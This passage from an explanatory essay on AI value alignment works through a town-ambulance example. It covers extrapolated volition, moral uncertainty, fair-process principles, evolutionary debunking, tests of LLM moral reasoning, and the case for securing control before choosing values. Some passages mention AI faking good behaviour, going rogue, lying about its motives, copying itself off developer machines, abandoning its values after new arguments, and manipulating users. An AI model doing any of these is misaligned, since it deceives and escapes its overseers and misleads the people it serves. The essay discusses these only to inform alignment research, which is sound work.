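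The method also assumes that people would become better, or at least no worse, as they learned and reflected. If a species' wishes instead grew crueller and more unanimous, the method would carry out those wishes. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would seek out "the light in human nature" but added that he wasn't sure about this part. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who is curious about a mathematical game. If enough education turned the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, it is hard to say whether the AI would have discovered the hunter-gatherer's wishes or replaced them.

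### Acting without knowing which theory is right

A designer who can't tell which moral theory is true could give each one some weight. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) compares several ways of doing this. Suppose the town thinks it 60% likely that the ambulance service should save as many lives as possible and 40% likely that it should give everybody a fair chance of rescue. An ambulance waiting in the town centre saves ten lives a year but can't reach the furthest village. One waiting at the crossroads saves nine and reaches everyone.

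| | Town centre | Crossroads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Save the most lives (60%) | 10 | 9 |
| Give everyone a fair chance (40%) | 0 | 10 |
| Weighted average | 6 | 9.4 |

Under a rule called *My Favorite Theory*, the town follows the theory it finds most likely, so the ambulance waits in the town centre. This ignores that the crossroads is only slightly worse according to the first theory, while the town centre is much worse according to the second. The weighted average takes both differences into account and favours the crossroads.

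But the table treats one point of fairness as equal to one life, and neither theory implies that. If a point of fairness is worth *k* lives, the crossroads wins when

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 10*k* > 0.6 × 10

or when *k* is more than 0.15. Somebody has to set *k*, just as somebody had to set the dollar value of survival for the dispatcher.

An unlikely theory can also determine the result. Suppose the town adds a third theory, with a probability of only 1%, under which keeping the ambulance in town is worth 1,000 points more than moving it. That theory adds 10 points for the town centre, while the other two, if they keep their relative weights, have a combined lead of about 3.4 points for the crossroads. The town would then keep the ambulance in the centre because of a theory it thinks is almost certainly false.

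Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach. In a moral parliament, delegates represent different moral theories, usually in proportion to how likely each theory seems, and negotiate or vote on what to do. Extreme theories may then have less influence, because delegates with 1% of the seats can't win by claiming that the stakes are enormous. Whoever assigns the probabilities still decides how many seats each theory gets, so if most seats went to theories on which only the mayor's friends matter, the parliament would favour those friends.

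### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles for AI, which people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, instead of searching for true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two common alignment targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", for giving too little guidance to systems that deal with several parties at once. For example, two callers may both want the only ambulance, and helping one harms the other. They also argue that both targets have the wrong kind of justification, because an AI system's conduct has to be justified to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process.

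Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, though the earlier objection still applies that somebody has to define a fair process. One well-known candidate for such a process is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, under which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Suppose an ambulance in the town centre takes 8 minutes to reach townspeople and 30 minutes to reach villagers, while one at the crossroads takes 18 minutes to reach either. Behind the veil, each person has a 55% chance of living in the town. Their expected wait is

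- town centre: 0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × 30 = 17.9 minutes
- crossroads: 18 minutes

Someone who wants the shortest expected wait chooses the town centre, where it is six seconds shorter, while someone who wants to avoid the worst result chooses the crossroads. Both have chosen impartially, so a designer must specify how much risk people should accept. *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* also puts impartial deliberation at the centre of its method for finding principles, so Gabriel and Franklin would have to answer the same question.

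Moving a problem can still be progress. Defendants sometimes accept a verdict they dislike because they think the trial was fair, and users might accept a chatbot's rules for the same reason. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that current methods, including crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions, lack this kind of legitimacy where reasonable people disagree. They also argue that these methods give too little reason to think the answers are correct. A fair process could supply the legitimacy, but its answers could still be wrong, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person.

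Agreed principles also leave choices to whoever applies them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of preference-training data. Suppose the town has agreed that its dispatcher must help the sickest patient and must never abandon a patient already on the way to hospital. If a sicker patient calls during a journey, the dispatcher has to rank the two principles. Razeghi points out that many such choices become visible only in a system's behaviour once people are using it.

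### Values that evolution may have debunked

All these proposals start from values that people already hold or would come to hold. Dale and Saad ask whether people should trust those values. In one of their examples, a person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that somebody gave them a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but the person no longer has a reason to hold it.

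In *evolutionary debunking arguments*, natural selection plays the role of the pill. According to these arguments, selection favoured values that helped people's ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Local arguments concern particular values, such as the desire for revenge or the preference for one's own species. The townspeople's feeling that their neighbours matter more than villagers might be another example, if it came from the advantages of loyalty in small groups. Global arguments apply to all moral values.

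Debunking could affect each of the earlier proposals. People who knew more might disown some of their present wishes, which would change their extrapolated volition. A fair process might have to exclude preferences that rest on group prejudice, or its idea of fairness might need revision if people have that idea only because it helped their ancestors cooperate. A designer weighing theories would change the probabilities assigned to them. If the argument about cooperation halved the town's odds on the fairness theory, from 40:60 to 20:60, the theory's probability would drop from 40% to 25%. A point of fairness would then have to be worth more than 0.3 lives, instead of 0.15, for the ambulance to move to the crossroads.

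In the most ambitious version, all human values are mistaken beyond repair. An engineer might respond by telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, but the engineer's judgement that this is the right instruction came from the same evolved mind as those values. Dale and Saad do not endorse this version and note that such global arguments are arguably the least plausible kind. Facts about evolution also can't determine by themselves which values to drop. Someone who discounts loyalty to neighbours because it evolved has to explain why they keep their concern for survival, which evolution favoured at least as strongly.

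The arguments create an engineering problem even if they are wrong. An AI system that first encounters one of them after release might find it convincing and change its values. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the arguments, because a capable system would probably find them and might infer that its developers had hidden them for a reason. A system that could never revise its values would avoid this danger, but it would also keep any prejudice that a sound argument would have removed.

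### The case for choosing later

Since nobody knows how to settle these questions, developers might do better to secure control of AI first and choose its values afterwards. This plan assumes what Gabriel calls the *simple thesis*, that engineers can solve the technical part of alignment in a way that lets people load whatever values they like later.

A rough calculation supports that order. If control is useless without good values, and good values are useless without control,

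P(good outcome) = P(control) × P(good values, given control)

Suppose the chance of control is 20% and the chance of good values is 50%, so a good outcome has a 10% chance. Raising the chance of control by ten points would bring it to 15%, while raising the chance of good values by ten points would bring it to 12%. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2004, comparing debates about an AI's values to planning a victory party before there was any prospect of winning the war. He also warned that a project could fail just as completely at the last step. If the chance of control rose to 80%, the same calculation would favour work on values.

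Philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, gives the most developed version. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, sets out four steps:

1. Make sure the AI follows instructions in situations where it couldn't successfully go rogue.
2. Make sure it isn't faking its good behaviour there.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until there is good reason to expect it to follow instructions in dangerous ones too.
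4. In dangerous situations, give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Carlsmith calls the last of the four steps "good instructions", meaning instructions good enough to prevent rogue behaviour, and thinks it may be comparatively straightforward. A general planning a coup could complete all four with an AI that never deceived the general or escaped.

Carlsmith's later essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* explains why the harder philosophical questions can mostly wait. It takes no sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, lie about its motives or copy itself out of its developer's computers. People often make mistakes about ethics, and most of those mistakes don't permanently ruin the future. An AI that is unsure can often ask. Carlsmith therefore wants people to take the next few steps well, then use safe AI systems to help with the questions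 that remain. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* similarly recommends building a more limited AI first, and suggests extrapolated volition as a possible target for the second AI.

Whether waiting is worth it depends on how much better the later choice would be and how likely people are to lose the chance to make it. If they would choose good values 50% of the time now and 80% later with AI help, waiting is better as long as the chance of losing the choice is below 37.5%.

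### How much AI could help

The 80% in that calculation assumes that AI systems will be good at this kind of work. How well a model judges scientific research would be weak evidence of this, because the same model could be better or worse at ethics.

Direct tests of moral reasoning have mixed results. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) returned to a benchmark in which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Leading models scored about 70% when they wrote free-form answers to 100 of the dilemmas. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the lists themselves, they covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. The models also raised many relevant points the philosophers had left out.

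This is good evidence that models can identify what matters in a case, but weaker evidence that they can weigh it, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86% of the points in its lists but scored only 54% on free answers. Zhu and Lazar also relied on other AI models to decide whether two points matched. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared six models with lay people and philosophers. The models did well on standard cases, but several did worse than lay people when the important facts were buried among irrelevant ones.

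*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the weighing more directly by giving five models pairs of wrongs that violated different principles, such as loyalty, fairness and sanctity, and asking which was worse. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. Otherwise, no ranking of the principles can explain its choices.

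Each model faced 12 sets of choices among seven principles, for 60 sets in all. In 36 sets (60%), the model's choices fitted a single ranking. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if the model had favoured one side of each pair at random, only about 0.24% of sets would have fitted a ranking, so the choices had considerable structure. But the model favoured the same ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets (13%). Presenting the two wrongs in the opposite order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm went from the most serious wrong to the second least serious.

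The models answered without writing out any reasoning, and they might do better if they could. People show similar order effects. Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging each model's answers produced neat and almost identical rankings for four of the five models. However, the averaged rankings often matched none of the separate sets. Someone who saw only the averages might have concluded that the models shared a stable morality.

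Even a perfect score would not have shown that a model had good values. Reversing a consistent ranking produces another consistent ranking, so a model that always considered physical harm the least serious wrong could pass all these tests. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't determine which ranking a model should have.

### Training an AI to do ethics

Future models may be much better philosophers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger is hopeful mainly because humans seem to know some philosophical truths even though evolution selected them for reproduction, not philosophy. If humans can do this, AI systems deliberately trained to think well should do better. Debunkers draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact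 about evolution, so this reason will not persuade them.

In the first of the essay's two plans, philosophers grade AI systems on how well they argue, not on whether the philosophers like their conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. But if each generation had a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, the standards would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. The best possible follower of Kant might also argue exactly as well as the best possible utilitarian, and then graders could never choose between them by their arguments.

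The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then trust the winners on ethics. This test could remove careless reasoners, but it couldn't separate two systems that agreed about every fact and disagreed about whether an ambulance should save lives or earn revenue, because they would make the same forecasts and prove the same theorems. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

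Carlsmith sees the same difficulty. Ethics never gets the kind of feedback that evidence may eventually give on whether a new AI system is safe. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to reason about ethics as humans do, and worries more about whether they will be inclined to. There may also be no objectively right way to extend human ideas to new cases. People would then want AI systems to do it their own way, and those ways differ from person to person.

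### What happens during the wait

Postponing the choice assumes that whatever people build in the meantime will accept the values they choose later. Gabriel doubts that this is automatic. As an earlier section explained, training by reward fits moral theories that maximise a total better than it fits rights. Suppose a dispatcher earns 30 points for each life it saves and loses 100 for taking an ambulance away from a patient already on board. It will leave the patient on board if diverting the ambulance would save three other people, but not if it would save four. A right that nobody may override has no such threshold. An infinite penalty would remove the threshold, but then even a tiny chance of a violation would outweigh any number of lives.

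Some of Gabriel's doubts look weaker than they did in 2020. Gabriel thought that theories such as Kant's would be hard to encode because they require a system to understand reasons, but current language models can discuss reasons at length. However, decisions about data can still limit which objectives a developer can choose later. For example, a developer who asks each rater for only one comparison may be unable to switch to an egalitarian objective without collecting new data. Gabriel concludes that if people want systems that can accept many different values, designers may have to aim for that deliberately.

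Waiting also gives power to whoever controls AI in the meantime. A company or government that can direct systems far more capable than anyone else's may be able to choose those systems' permanent values without consulting anybody, and instruction-following gives it no reason to consult. Corrigible systems would keep the choice open for their overseers, who might exclude everyone else from it. Yudkowsky's rule against one-way steps in the initial procedure would help, but somebody has to enforce it on the people in charge. By the time the public makes the choice, the AI systems it has been using might also have changed its views.

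Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* raises a different objection, to loading a finished set of values at any time. It combines the is-ought gap with two other problems. One comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so there is no correct way to weigh them against each other. The other is that powerful AI changes the world in ways that change what values mean. For example, developers might train an assistant to act only with its user's consent, which at the time means a clear "yes". Years later, users might say yes because they have grown attached to the assistant, and its developers would have to decide whether that still counts as consent.

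Known solutions to these problems conflict with one another. A designer could respect Berlin's point by keeping several objectives without ranking them, but the system has to act, and choosing an action ranks them. The designer could take a ranking from people's behaviour, but that doesn't show how people ought to rank liberty and equality. Whatever the designer chooses will become outdated as AI changes the world. Spizzirri therefore concludes that a fixed set of values is not enough for highly autonomous systems, though it may be adequate for narrow tools. Spizzirri argues that regular retraining doesn't solve the problem, because it only replaces one fixed set of values with a newer one.

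This argument is persuasive against treating any choice of values as final, whether people make it now or after a long wait, but less persuasive as a case for Spizzirri's alternative. That alternative is a system whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, and Spizzirri admits that nobody knows whether it is possible. If such a system developed among people who despised villagers, it might learn to despise them too. Spizzirri defines robust alignment as keeping the same underlying commitments in new situations, which a system could do even if its commitments were bad.

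Some choices can't wait. Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation, because people will be working with AI systems that could manipulate them long before those systems help to settle any philosophical question. For example, an assistant that helps a town council choose its ambulance policy has to decide which facts to mention first and whether to describe a dying villager by name or as a statistic. Any answer it gives may influence the vote. Its developers need a rule about which kinds of influence are acceptable before they can safely ask the assistant what that rule should be.
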